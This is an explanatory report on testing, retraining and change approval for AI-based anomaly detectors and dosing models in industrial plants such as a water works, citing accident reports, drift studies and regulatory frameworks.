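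They see more promise in using such models to detect when a plant's behaviour changes. An alert at the start of an attack might be all that control-room staff need. But the error also jumped at sharp changes in normal operation, so the model might react to a pump starting up at the water works much as it would to an intruder.

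## Can a defence be tested on a plant that cannot stop?

Engineers can test most of a defence on simulators, spare controllers or copied data, without touching the running plant. They still won't know exactly how the whole plant would respond to a real attack. Attacking the live plant would show them, but much milder tests have caused accidents. It is also hard to show that failures such as false shutdowns are rare enough, because that can take more years of trouble-free running than one plant can provide.

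### How a test can upset a plant

Active scanning, the mildest kind of intrusive test, sends messages to devices to find out what they are and what software they run. Penetration testers try to break in as an attacker would. Fault injection causes a failure on purpose, for example by disconnecting a sensor, to see how the rest of the system responds. Testers can also feed hostile inputs to a machine-learning model, such as false cloudiness readings to the dosing model at the water works. An operator with a new AI-based detector could want any of these tests, because the detector's users need to know which devices it monitors and whether it detects an attack.

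Even a harmless message takes a PLC some time to process. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Niedermaier, Malchow and colleagues, 2018) shows that a PLC handles network communication in every cycle, just before it writes its outputs. If a burst of messages prolongs that step, the PLC changes its outputs late.

How much a delay matters depends on the process. Suppose a scan delays one output by 300 milliseconds. If water enters the intake tank at 60 cubic metres an hour, closing the inlet valve that late lets in an extra five litres. In a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres, the level rises by half a millimetre. But the same delay would make a machine that fills a half-litre bottle in one second overfill it by 30%.

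A scan can also make a controller fail completely. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, gives several reasons. Controllers often have processors generations out of date and networks so slow that a scan can swamp them. Their network software may contain errors that go unnoticed in regular use but that a scan can trigger, because a scanner sends a much wider range of messages than the plant does. Since a controller's outputs move equipment, a malfunctioning controller can start a motor or open a valve.

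### Accidents caused by testing

Duggan describes three accidents. Two involved a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices reply. In the first, the network controlled nine-foot robotic arms, and one arm swung through 180 degrees although its controller had been in standby. The person in the room was out of its reach. In the second, a sweep meant only to list the devices on a chip factory's network froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third, consultants testing a gas company's office network strayed into a part connected to the SCADA system and locked it up. The company could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

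NIST retold all three accidents in 2023, but it cites the Sandia report, so its account is not independent evidence. Duggan gives no dates, places or company names, and the accidents happened more than 20 years ago. They show that a ping sweep can cause physical harm, but not how often this happens.

A better documented accident happened at NASA. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2017), a news report on an audit by NASA's inspector general, describes a vulnerability scan that made equipment fail and cut off contact with an Earth science spacecraft. NASA could not collect data until the spacecraft's next pass.

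Other accidents, unrelated to testing, exposed similar weaknesses. In 2006 the PLCs at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant stopped responding, two water pumps failed, and staff had to shut down a reactor manually. According to NIST, later tests showed that these PLCs crashed when they received too much network traffic. The plant's backup PLC was on the same network.

Software changes have caused damage too. In 2008 an update to one Windows computer at the Hatch nuclear plant reset data in the control system. Safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water and triggered a 48-hour shutdown. *Industrial Control System Security within NASA's Critical and Supporting Infrastructure* (2017), by the NASA Office of Inspector General, describes a security patch that caused a reboot, which stopped the monitoring equipment in a large engineering oven. The resulting fire destroyed spacecraft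 hardware. Nobody discovered it for 3.5 hours because the reboot had also interfered with the alarm.

These cases matter for AI-based detectors because installing one on a plant computer is also a software change, even if the detector only monitors traffic. Running the detector on a separate machine that receives a copy of the traffic avoids most of this risk.

### Whether modern controllers tolerate active queries

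Dale Peterson's blog (2013) endorsed the advice of Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist, that engineers should consider every device "fragile by default". Later measurements suggest that only some devices are fragile.

Niedermaier and colleagues connected 16 industrial devices from six manufacturers to a test rig. They flooded the devices with network traffic for ten minutes at a time and measured the timing of their electrical outputs. One Wago controller stopped, and another's cycle became more than 1,000 times longer. A Schneider controller slowed by a factor of more than ten, while a Crouzet controller showed no measurable change. An ordinary scan sends far less traffic than these floods, but they also found that well-known scanning tools measurably affected PLCs. The following year the US government published an advisory on the problem, naming products from five manufacturers.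 WaterISAC's *PLC Cycle Time Influences (Update A) (ICSA-19-106-03)* (2019) passed the advisory on to water companies.

In *Impact of Active Scanning Tools for Device Discovery in Industrial Networks*, Hanka, Niedermaier and colleagues (2021) tested five scanning tools on seven PLCs. Most of the PLCs showed effects ranging from a few milliseconds to several hundred, but the tests also showed that a scan can collect the necessary information without affecting a PLC. An operator can therefore scan some controllers safely, but has to find out which tools suit which controllers, preferably by testing them on a spare device.

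Robustness certification covers only part of that question. To earn one certificate, Achilles Level 2, a controller has to keep switching an output on and off every half second while the tester sends it heavy traffic. The timing can be off by up to 4%, or about 40 milliseconds in each one-second cycle. One of the certified devices on Niedermaier's rig, a Siemens S7-314, has a program cycle of less than a millisecond, and its timing became more erratic under load. The Achilles test would not detect a change that small, though few processes would be affected by it.

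Another scheme, ISASecure EDSA, allows devices on networks other than Ethernet to reduce or stop communication under heavy load, as long as they maintain their essential services. A certified PLC could therefore keep the tank at the right level while sending no readings to the control room or to any detector that depends on them.

Specialists still disagree about how much active scanning is worth. Wilson (2026) notes in *ICS Asset Inventory* that some vendors call passive traffic analysis the "gold standard" for OT, while other professionals say active methods find substantially more information. Many people in this debate have something to sell. runZero, which makes a network scanner, calls the fragility of OT inexcusable in its blog post *Operational technology (OT)* and mocks the practice of scanning only outside working hours. Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, describes passive monitoring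 as the traditional foundation but published a paper in 2025 on adding active collection.

### What passive examination can replace

Duggan suggests replacing each step of an ordinary penetration test with methods that send nothing to the running system.

| What the tester wants to know | Usual method | Safer substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices are on the network | Ping sweep | Read the address tables in switches and routers, trace the cables, or listen to traffic |
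| Which services each device offers | Port scan | List the open ports from the device itself, or scan a duplicate |
| Which known weaknesses those services have | Vulnerability scan | Read the software version on the device and look it up in a public list, or scan a duplicate |

Duggan expects these substitutes to provide most, if not all, of the same information, but Hanka and colleagues consider listening to traffic unworkable for identifying devices on decentralised networks with old equipment. A listening tool has to be where the traffic passes, and it cannot detect a PLC that sends no traffic. Tracing cables would find that PLC but would take much more work.

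Duggan wants control-room staff to know whenever a SCADA system is undergoing a security assessment and to be ready to deal with problems. If the plant can run manually, people who know how to run it that way should be present.

NIST similarly suggests that operators may need to start network monitoring in a listening mode, using a switch port that copies traffic or a separate tap on the cable. Most AI-based detectors can work this way. But to measure how many attacks a detector misses, the operator needs a system other than the live plant to attack.

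### From simulation to planned outages

The least realistic substitute is a simulation, in which software models both the process and its controls. Engineers can overflow a simulated tank as often as they like and test slow attacks, such as raising a sensor reading over several hours while keeping it within its normal range. But a simulation contains only the behaviour that someone thought to include. If the real inlet valve sticks in cold weather and the simulation omits this, a detector that does well in the simulation may still raise false alarms at the plant every winter.

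A virtual controller runs the plant's control program on an ordinary computer. It reacts to a false level reading with the same logic as the real controller, so it can expose mistakes in that logic. CISA and its partners say virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling. At 100 times normal speed, a month of operation takes about seven hours. But the ordinary computer has a faster processor and different network software, so a virtual controller may keep running during a scan that would stop the real one.

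A digital twin is a detailed simulation of one plant, kept up to date with data from that plant. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, used a twin to train two AI systems. One learns by trial and error to disrupt the process as much as possible without being detected. The other is a detector that trains on the attacks the first one discovers. They tested this on SWaT and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers often simulate, and found that training the two against each other made the detector significantly better at catching new attacks. This approach could produce attack examples without endangering equipment, but the examples are only as realistic as the twin.

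Malikussaid and Sutiyo warn that a twin becomes less accurate as equipment wears or engineers change the process. Suppose the twin of the water works assumes that a pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour, but wear has reduced this to 57. After an hour without correction, the twin's estimate of the intake tank's level would be 30 centimetres too high. If engineers widened the detector's tolerance to allow for this error, the detector could miss an attacker who diverted three cubic metres an hour. Correcting the twin continuously from the level sensor would remove the error, but an attacker who falsified that sensor would make the twin's estimate wrong too.

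Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real controller to a simulated process. The simulator supplies the sensor signals and calculates how the process responds to the controller's outputs. The ProvICS testbed, for example, connects real controllers to a simulated chemical reactor. Testers can scan, flood or crash the controller and measure its timing. Niedermaier's rig had no simulated process, but it shows why real hardware is worth including, because a simulation of the process could not have predicted which of the 16 devices would stop.

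The results apply to a particular model and firmware version, so the rig has to match the plant. Matching controllers that are 20 years old may be difficult, and a small waterworks may not be able to afford a rig. The case for separate test systems predates AI defences, though. A petrol pipeline in Bellingham, Washington, ruptured in 1999, and the resulting fire killed three people. The pipeline's SCADA system had performed poorly before and during the leak, and NIST notes that investigators recommended an offline system for testing changes to the SCADA database.

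In shadow mode, a defence runs on live data, but its outputs do not affect the plant. This exposes it to the plant's real noise, maintenance work and staff habits. Engineers can count a detector's false alarms before anyone has to act on them, and compare the dosing model's recommendations with the doses the plant used. But they cannot see what would have happened if the plant had followed the model. If the model recommends 10% less chlorine than the existing controller every afternoon, they cannot tell from the log whether the water would have stayed safe at the lower dose.

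Engineers can also feed altered live readings to a spare copy of the model. This tests the model against hostile inputs under current conditions but, as with an edited recording, the plant does not react to the altered readings.

Engineers can test the installed equipment during a planned outage. With the pumps isolated, they can scan the PLCs, disconnect sensors and send false commands. But they have to share the time with repair crews, and a test may cause a fault that appears only after the restart. The process is also not running normally, so a one-class detector would probably flag much of the outage as abnormal. These tests also cannot show how an attack would affect a plant in full operation.

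### Staged testing in the joint guidance

CISA and its partners recommend testing in three stages, which use several of these substitutes. The first tests, on dedicated equipment, can be crude because crude tests are quick to repeat. Later tests can include hardware in the loop, and the AI system should enter the live plant only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. The agencies also want operators to check that the system causes no harmful delays, works with existing equipment and uses only approved connections.

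Instead of doing some of this work themselves, operators can ask vendors how they tested the product and whether the tests covered the relevant operating systems and protocols. This helps a small waterworks without a test rig, and it supports the disclosure view. But a vendor can test only the configurations it knows about, and many old plants have unusual ones.

The guidance does not define "sufficient", so an operator has to decide how many tests to run and what results to accept. It also advises against exposing production data in test environments. This makes realistic testing harder, because the plant's own recordings are often the most useful test data. An operator who uses them on a test rig has to protect the rig almost as carefully as the plant.

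### How long trouble-free running has to last

Suppose a detector at the water works can shut down the pumps on its own, and the operator will accept no more than one false shutdown in ten years. The operator runs it in shadow mode and counts the shutdowns it would have ordered. If these occur independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the probability of seeing none in *T* years is

e<sup>−*λT*</sup>.

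The operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

*λ* = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*.

After a one-year trial with no false shutdowns, the operator can rule out only rates above three a year. Ruling out rates above one in ten years takes 30 years without a false shutdown, which is longer than many controllers last. One false shutdown during the trial raises the requirement to about 47 years, and two raise it to 63.

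Even a good detector can easily fail this test. One that averages a false shutdown every 30 years, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30 years without one.

Thirty similar plants could collect 30 plant-years in a single year if they all ran the same version of the detector with the same settings and their failures were independent. The failures would not be independent if, for example, a vendor's faulty update affected every plant on the same day. A single year also contains only one winter and perhaps no serious drought, however many plants take part.

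Pooling also hides differences between plants. A year without false shutdowns at 30 plants shows that they would have at most about three a year between them, or an average of one per plant every ten years. But all three could come from one plant with an unusual pump. The pooled result is weaker evidence for an operator whose plant differs from the others.

Engineers can also gain time by replaying old recordings through the detector. If the plant's historian holds ten years of data that nobody used to train or tune the detector, they can replay it in days. The recordings must cover every sensor the detector uses, sampled often enough, and the plant must not have changed too much since. Many recordings will not meet these conditions, but checking takes little time compared with waiting ten years.

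The calculation also assumes that the detector stays the same, so each retraining weakens the evidence collected so far. It covers only random failures. An attacker who learned how to trigger a false shutdown could cause one the next day, even after 30 years without any.

### Safety cases for software that is hard to predict

A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "the detector will not endanger the water supply", into smaller claims that engineers can support with evidence. Hardware-in-the-loop tests could show that the detector does not slow the PLCs, and a shadow trial could put an upper bound on the rate of false alarms. Evidence about inputs that nobody has tried is much harder to find.

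Standards offer little help with this so far. CISA and its partners note that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of infrastructure. The three European documents they list cover the security of AI models and their data, so following them would not show that a model recommends safe doses.

The BCS article suggests that the amount of testing could depend on the type of algorithm, how engineers implement it and what they use it for. An organisation would need qualified staff or a trusted partner to judge this. They might also conclude that simple rules would be enough, or that the software does not need live access to the plant.

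Algorithms that always give the same answer to the same input still differ in how easily engineers can check them. A decision tree five yes-or-no questions deep has at most 32 paths, which an engineer can read in an afternoon. A random forest of 100 such trees combines their votes in too many ways to check one by one. A reinforcement-learning system that continues to learn in service is even harder to check, because it may behave differently tomorrow from the version engineers tested today.

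The article gives no scale for the amount of testing, but its argument could apply to the water works as follows.

| Software | Main danger | Evidence a safety case might need |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that analyses exported data | Misleading advice | A review of every path and a check against past records |
| One-class detector that listens and raises alerts | False alarms that distract staff | A shadow trial, and proof that the detector cannot send commands |
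| Detector that can stop the pumps | A false shutdown | Tests with hardware in the loop, and many plant-years of clean running |
| Reinforcement-learning system that sets the chlorine dose | An unsafe dose | All of these tests, separate limits on the dose, and new evidence whenever the system learns |

Whether software runs online is only a rough guide to its danger. An offline model that recommends next month's chlorine settings could do more harm than an online detector that only displays a warning, if staff follow the recommendation without checking it. CISA and its partners warn that relying on AI can reduce human oversight and weaken the skills staff need to run a plant manually. The amount of testing should probably depend more on how quickly someone would notice an error and whether they could still correct it.

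The BCS article points out that a nuclear power station has different concerns when generating electricity than during an outage, so a safety case might allow a tool in one state and forbid it in the other.

Engineers can also plan for the model to fail. The agencies recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, and adding the AI system's possible failures to existing safety procedures. The switch back can be ordinary logic with few states, so engineers can test it thoroughly on a rig and again during an outage. Choosing a threshold that catches a wrong but plausible dose is still difficult.

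## How often must a model be retrained, and who approves the change?

Nobody seems to have followed an AI-based detector in a working plant for long enough to show how often it needs retraining. Short recordings and testbed data suggest that some detectors go out of date within days, while others tested on the same data keep working. Someone also has to check and approve each retrained version, so a plant that accepts changes once a quarter will always run a model that is weeks or months old. Medical regulators have gone furthest in working out how to approve such changes. The rules for power and water are mostly written for software that stays the same until someone installs a new version.

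### Where drift comes from

At the water works, a worn pump delivers less water for the same power. Autumn rain makes the river cloudier, so the plant doses more chemicals. Engineers raise a target level, replace a flow meter or clean the filters on a different day. Each of these changes can move the readings away from those the model learned from, even though none is an attack. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of plants that filter water through membranes, adds ageing membranes and new cleaning chemicals to the list.

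Maintenance can cause drift even when the process stays the same. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a Vestas wind turbine where the relationship between one blade sensor's readings and the power output shifted from 2021. A recalibration caused the shift, but in the data the turbine seemed to produce the same power from less wind.

The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift, which call for different responses. A replacement pump changes the data abruptly, so the model needs new data soon afterwards. Wear changes the data gradually, which leaves time to plan. Seasons recur, so a model trained on a full year may not need retraining for them. If engineers retrained it each autumn on only the last three months, they would remove the previous winter from its training data just before the next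 winter began.

### How engineers can tell that a model has drifted

Engineers can check the dosing model against laboratory samples, which show whether the dose was right. Without real attacks to test a detector against, they have to rely on indirect signs of whether it works.

One sign is the alarm rate. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, built a detector that gives each ten-second period an error score *s*<sub>*t*</sub> and measures how much the score has risen since the previous period:

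*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

It raises an alarm when *c*<sub>*t*</sub> reaches a threshold that only 0.1% of periods exceeded during normal running. As long as the plant stays the same, this should produce about one false alarm every three hours. If alarms become much more frequent and stay that way, the plant has probably changed.

Engineers can also compare the distribution of recent readings with the training data, but this also causes false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common methods on a public dataset about personal income. One gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples. The usual statistical correction for running many tests reduced false alarms but often made the methods miss more real drift. If the water works tested 50 sensors every day at the usual 5% significance level, it would wrongly find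 drift in two or three of them on an average day. At a 0.1% level, it would average one false alarm every 20 days but take longer to notice real drift.

Neither method can tell drift from a slow attack. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending alarms after a lasting change, retraining on the new conditions and then resuming. This would let an intruder switch off the detector by causing a lasting change. The paper also suggests scheduling retraining around known changes in process settings, which is safer because engineers can match the change to a work order.

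### What measurements on industrial data show

Koistinen and colleagues had recordings of the SWaT testbed from three different years, which is rare. They trained their detector on normal data from 2015 and ran it on six days of normal operation from 2017. It raised three to four false alarms an hour, about ten times the intended rate. Many of them came from a chemical analyser called AIT201.

They then tried retraining the model on the 2017 data and, separately, keeping the 2015 model and recalculating only its alarm threshold. Both kept false alarms at the intended rate in recordings from 2019, but neither detected the 2019 attacks effectively. Koistinen and colleagues suspect that changes to the testbed had altered the relationships between readings. The 2019 recordings of the physical process last about four hours each and contain 11 attacks in total, too few for a firm conclusion. Because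 the recordings are two years apart, nobody can tell whether the model went out of date in two weeks or in 20 months.

AIT201's readings had shifted much earlier. According to *DAICS* (2020), its conductivity readings ranged from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the 2015 training data, and from 168 to 267 in the test data from the following days. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) left all of SWaT's chemical analysers out of training because their baselines shifted by as much as 18 standard deviations between records. Leaving them out avoids the false alarms but would make an attack on the water's chemistry harder to detect.

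The choice of detector matters as much as the plant. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, took the errors that five detectors had made on SWaT, WADI and HAI, which gave them 15 combinations. They summarised each moment's errors *r* in one number,

*e* = ½ (*r* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*r* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average error in normal training data and *Σ* describes how much the errors usually vary and which of them vary together. They set a threshold that 1% of the training data exceeded. On SWaT's later normal data, four of the detectors exceeded it 78–80% of the time. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, exceeded it only 1.3% of the time. This is good evidence for the redesign view, since a method that hardly drifts needs little retraining. GeCo separated attacks from normal operation well on SWaT but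 poorly on WADI, though, so its stability does not make it the best choice everywhere.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether regular updates help. They did not change the detectors, but recalculated *μ* and *Σ* every hour from a recent 12-hour period, pausing these updates when alarms were unusually frequent. They recommended updating only when typical recent values of *e* were more than 10 times the value expected if nothing had changed. Updates improved four of the seven combinations above that limit and worsened all eight at or below it.

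| Policy | Average AUC over 15 combinations |
|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 |
| Always update | 0.759 |
| Update only where the ratio is above 10 | 0.809 |

Updating everything was therefore hardly better than updating nothing. The ratio used the whole recording, which an engineer at a running plant would not have. The rule also did not work reliably on a dataset of short batch processes, where updates helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings it selected. The experiment tested a change to the reference, not full retraining, which might give different results.

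The most direct evidence from a working plant covers only 24 hours. In *Temporal Phase Shifts in SCADA Networks*, Markman, Wool and Cardenas (2018) analysed 69 million packets sent over 935 communication channels at a large US water treatment plant. They trained a model of each channel's message patterns on the first half of the day and tested it on the second. Average accuracy seemed to decay steadily over the following hours, but 180 channels had a high rate of anomalies in at least one 15-minute period, and those they inspected had changed suddenly. In one channel, accuracy dropped and then recovered about five hours later without retraining.

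The training data had missed some of the plant's normal phases. Markman and colleagues solved this by sampling training data from the whole day. Their result fits the view of Kus and colleagues that industrial traffic stays largely unchanged over time, provided the recording is long enough to include every phase.

### Where the case for frequent retraining is thin

Even the newest work on real plant data rarely measures how a detector's performance decays over time. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a liquid-sodium test facility, but drew the test periods from the same months as the training data. Blakely states that the results do not show how well a detector performs on later data. The facility was also in a steady state in 96.4% of the recorded segments, with no start-ups or shutdowns, which are among the times a detector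 is most likely to go wrong.

Other figures come from simulation or serve only as examples. *BALLAST* (2026) altered the equipment settings in a digital twin to imitate wear and concluded that the model needed retraining beyond about 15% drift. It estimated that retraining would take two to four days but did not measure this. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) mentions daily or weekly retraining for slow drift, without testing whether a plant needs it that often. In *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), detectors for electrical substations lost between 0.44 and 0.81 of their F1 score on a second dataset. The loss is weak evidence of how a detector ages in one place, because the second dataset came from a different testbed.

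Studies from outside industry differ on whether models need frequent retraining. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that models lost quality with age in healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware detector with a fixed threshold, meant to give 0.1% false positives, reached 0.62% in one month of a 14-month dataset, while monthly retraining kept the rate below 0.2% in all but one month. But *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that less frequent retraining did not reduce accuracy, and *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found mostly steady performance in forecasts of computer capacity, with occasional abrupt changes. Monthly retraining is probably too frequent for most process data, because equipment such as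 a pump changes more slowly than malware, whose developers are trying to avoid detection. However, a supervised detector that has to recognise new attacks is closer to the malware case.

The best interval also depends on what retraining costs. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) counts staff time, data cleaning and the risk of deploying a new model against the accuracy gained. In a simple version, each retraining takes *C* hours of work, and the weekly time lost to false alarms grows by *k* hours for every week since the last one. Retraining every *T* weeks then costs an average of

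*C*/*T* + *kT*/2

hours a week, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/*k*). If retraining takes 80 hours and *k* is one hour, the best interval is about 13 weeks. If the model ages ten times more slowly, it is 40 weeks. The formula leaves out missed attacks, which nobody at the plant can count, and doesn't apply to abrupt changes.

Adjusting a model's output is often easier than retraining the model. Process plants already use soft sensors, models that estimate a quantity such as product quality between laboratory tests. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), shifting a soft sensor's output towards the laboratory results is more popular than retraining it. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) limits such corrections so that the validated model stays in service and the system returns to it when conditions are unclear. For a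 detector, the equivalent is changing the threshold. Shi and colleagues found that a moving threshold cut one detector's false positive rate on SWaT from about 80% to 3.3% while it still caught 71% of attack samples.

### What one retraining involves

Someone first has to collect recent data that cover the plant's normal phases, and mark any faults, repairs and unusual jobs. Engineers then check the data for tampering, for example by comparing sensor readings with laboratory samples and maintenance records. Training may take minutes for a set of MinMax limits or days for a large neural network. Validation compares the new version with the old one on stored recordings, on a test rig and in shadow mode. Then a named person approves the change, engineers install it, and the old version stays available in case the new one fails.

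Most of the delay comes from the steps around training. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a paper on visual product inspection, reports that correcting a model in regulated manufacturing can take weeks to months. The quality engineers who see the errors usually cannot retrain the model themselves.

Suppose the water works needs two weeks to validate a model and has one maintenance window every 13 weeks. If engineers stop collecting data two weeks before a window, the newest training data are two weeks old at installation. The model then runs until the next window, when those data are 15 weeks old.

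| Validation | Time between windows | Age of newest data at installation | Age at replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 13 weeks | 2 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 1 week | 13 weeks | 1 week | 14 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2 weeks, ending just too late for a window | 13 weeks | 15 weeks | 28 weeks |

Faster validation hardly helps unless the windows also come more often. It can even do harm, because two weeks in shadow mode is already a short test. By the calculation used earlier for false shutdowns, two weeks without a false alarm rules out only false-alarm rates above about one every five days.

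The timing is worst for abrupt changes, because engineers usually replace equipment in the same window as they install the new model. If they fit a new pump that day, the model, trained on data from the old pump, is out of date as soon as the plant restarts. A suitable replacement could be ready by the fourth week, after two weeks of collecting new data and two of validation, but it could not be installed until the thirteenth.

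A detector that runs on a separate machine and only receives data may not have to wait for a window. The operator can then install a new version as soon as it has been validated and approved, which would shorten the pump example from 13 weeks to about four. Tools further from the process can be updated even faster. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the electricity company EDF that compares each day's production forecasts with three years of history and emails the most unusual ones to experts. The system adds new data to its history every day. These updates carry little risk because an error only wastes some of an expert's reading time.

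### Poisoning through the retraining data

An attacker can use retraining to change what the detector classifies as normal. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes an intruder who controls some of a plant's sensors and shifts their readings slowly enough to avoid any alarm. The plant records these readings as normal, and the detector learns them when it is next retrained.

Under the MinMax limits from the earlier example, the tank's alarm sounds above 2.5 metres, which is 0.1 metres above the highest level in the training data. An attacker lets the level rise to just under 2.5 metres while engineers are collecting new data, so retraining raises the limit to almost 2.6. If the attacker repeats this each time, after five retrainings the limit is close to three metres, where the tank overflows. This takes more than a year with quarterly retraining but about five weeks with weekly retraining.

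Long attacks can also enter the data without any special effort by the attacker. SWaT contains an attack that lasts about ten hours. When Shi and colleagues updated one detector's reference every hour, the updates absorbed part of that attack, and the AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.771. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent brought the AUC back to 0.802, but did not restore another detector's performance. Pausing also cannot help against an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold.

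Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor gives better protection. *Unsupervised Multi-Sensor Condition Monitoring of AODD Pump Systems* recommends keeping the first healthy recording of a pump as the reference. Engineers make a new recording after maintenance, once staff have confirmed that the pump is running normally, and check it against the original. At the water works, requiring an engineer's explanation before any limit moves more than 0.1 metres from its original value would stop the attack at the second retraining. Physical rules, such as the tank's water balance, would give a further check because they don't depend on the training data.

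### Continual refinement and a known good state

CISA and its partners advise operators to "continuously update and refine" their models with new plant data, to improve precision and reduce errors. In the same guidance, they advise maintaining a "known good state" so that operators know when to restore a system from backup. An operator can do both by refining a copy outside the plant and installing only versions that pass validation. The agencies' advice to validate and refine models in simulated environments before deployment supports this approach. But they don't specify how often to retrain models or who should approve a new version.

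A known good version also becomes less reliable as the plant changes. If the water works restores last year's detector after a failed update, it may raise alarms about every pump replaced since. The operator therefore needs to store the training data, settings and test results with each version, and retest the stored version after major changes to the plant. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* similarly recommends version control and a way to restore earlier versions, because continuous retraining can make a model perform worse under earlier conditions or gradually move it outside the range that engineers validated.

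Some research designs retrain too often for anyone to review every version. The detector that Malikussaid and Sutiyo trained against an AI attacker, for example, is meant to keep retraining indefinitely. A plant could still use such a system to produce an occasional candidate for approval.

### Approval rules for power, safety systems and AI

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid. NERC's *CIP-010-4* requires utilities to record a baseline for their more important control systems. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, installed and custom software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise any change from this baseline, first work out which security controls it could affect, and check those controls afterwards. For the most important systems, the utility must also test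 the change before putting it into production, where technically feasible. The utility approves its own changes, and auditors can later inspect the records.

The baseline does not mention model weights. A new model that arrives as a new software version clearly counts as a change, but a detector that retrains itself may keep the same version number. Texas RE, the body that oversees compliance in Texas, tells utilities to check their most important systems for changes at least every 35 days. A detector that retrained weekly could be retrained five times between checks without changing anything listed in the baseline. A newer standard, CIP-015-1, requires monitoring inside utility networks. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) reports that utilities keep asking what "baseline" means in that standard, because the idea is fundamentally different from the one in CIP-010-4.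 For a detector that learns normal traffic, the learned pattern is also a baseline, and it has to change whenever the network does.

Functional-safety rules are stricter. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, requires anyone modifying such a system to analyse how the change could affect safety, obtain formal authorisation, and return to the design and testing stages it affects. Its 2010 edition advises against AI-based fault correction at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is more open to AI and classifies uses by how directly they influence a safety function, but it sets no requirements. A detector that only sends alerts would normally fall outside the safety function, so its operator could retrain it without reassessing the shutdown system. A detector that can stop the pumps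 would be much harder to separate from the safety function.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented are not substantial. An operator who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties, which is a strong reason to leave retraining of the dosing model to the vendor.

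These duties probably do not apply to most AI-based detectors, because the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components that count as high-risk in critical infrastructure. The dosing model could still count as high-risk. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

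### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

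A plan for the detector at the water works might allow engineers to:

- retrain on the latest 12 months of data, with the same sensors and the same type of model;
- move any limit by up to 0.1 metres from its original value;
- install the new version only if it catches every change in a stored set of artificial attacks and raises no more false alarms than the old one on stored recordings;
- return to the old version within an hour.

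The plant manager could approve the retraining plan once, and a shift engineer could then sign off each retraining against it. Adding a sensor, changing the type of model or allowing the model to stop the pumps would require a full review. This would shorten approval but not the wait for a maintenance window.

The FDA's method relies partly on a regulator that examines products before sale, which power and water mostly lack. NERC audits how utilities manage changes but does not approve detectors, and no US regulator approves a water company's detector before installation. The plan for changing a model would therefore have to be part of a contract, a safety case or the operator's own procedures. Nuclear power is an exception, because US operators can already make some changes without a licence amendment if a written evaluation shows that the changes meet set criteria.

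The second is test data with known answers. A manufacturer can test a retrained model on scans for which doctors have confirmed the diagnosis. The water works can measure false alarms after each retraining, but it has only artificial attacks for checking whether detection has got worse. Advance approval would therefore be better suited to simple recalibration, and to one-class detectors that only raise alerts, than to a model that sets a chlorine dose. The laboratory samples would help check the dosing model's ordinary accuracy, but not its resistance to deliberate attacks.

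### Changes the operator did not choose

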